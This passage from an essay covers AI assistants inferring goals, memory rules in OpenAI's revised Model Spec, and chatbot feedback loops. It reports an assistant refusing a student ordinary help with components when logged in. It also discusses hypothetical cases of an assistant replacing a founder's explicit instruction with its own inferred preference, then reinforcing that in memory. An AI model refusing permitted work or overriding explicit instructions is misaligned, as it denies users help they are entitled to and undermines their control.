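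*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would make such cases easier to handle. It would mark which goals a person has endorsed and which the system has only inferred, and people could revise both. Inference is still useful, because people often leave out objectives that they recognise as important once someone suggests them. But the paper cites a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated goals that were just as relevant and better formulated.

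Asking for confirmation can discourage people from acting. In Yang's experiment, merely offering an opinion reduced the share of people who sent their letter from 88% to 61%. Yang therefore recommends pausing only when the stakes justify it. Yang also says an assistant should disclose, outside the document, any important departure from the request and get explicit approval for it.

### OpenAI's rules for memory and intent

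On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The aim is to serve what people value, and their instructions are usually the clearest sign of what that is.

The word "ordinarily" leaves room for judgement, but the Spec limits it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

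A new part of the Spec covers memory and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) picks out several rules:

- A preference that the model has inferred from context never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. (A developer's instructions outrank a user's.)
- A request made in one situation does not become a lasting preference unless the user says so.
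- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.

Under these rules, replacing the founder's decision with a pause would clearly be wrong. Asking her about it first could be acceptable, given the stakes. The programmer's case is harder because the same person explicitly gave both the rule and the later request. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

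The Spec also says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. In one of Yang's reports, an assistant refused to help a logged-in engineering student choose components for an aerospace project, but gave detailed help in a signed-out session. The student couldn't tell whether the stored history was responsible, and a partial list of remembered context might not have made this clear. KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

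### A tighter feedback loop

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that conversation with a chatbot may connect observation, adaptation and influence more closely than a social media feed does. It gives four reasons. A chatbot can write a new reply for each person, whereas a feed mostly chooses among existing items. It can use people's explanations, such as why they disliked a suggestion. With memory, it can carry an assumption from one session to the next. And because people use the same assistant for work, shopping and relationships, an inference from one part of life can affect advice in another.

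They present this as a hypothesis and give no measurements showing that chatbots influence people more than feeds do. Some of the same features should also make errors easier to correct. A feed records only that someone skipped a video, whereas a chatbot's user can say she has changed her mind. In the experiment on covert political arguments, eight weeks of conversation barely changed people's views. Li and colleagues also cite a four-week trial in which neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation people were assigned significantly affected the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but heavier use may not have been the cause.

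Lock-in makes it harder for users to correct the system in words, which is the main advantage of conversation. Suppose the founder asks for an email saying that the company will stay private, receives one saying that the plan to go public is paused, and sends it without noticing. An assistant that learns from what users accept, as Coco does, would count the email as a success. Its memory would record that she paused the plan, making the assistant more likely to discount her instruction the next time she asked to abandon it.
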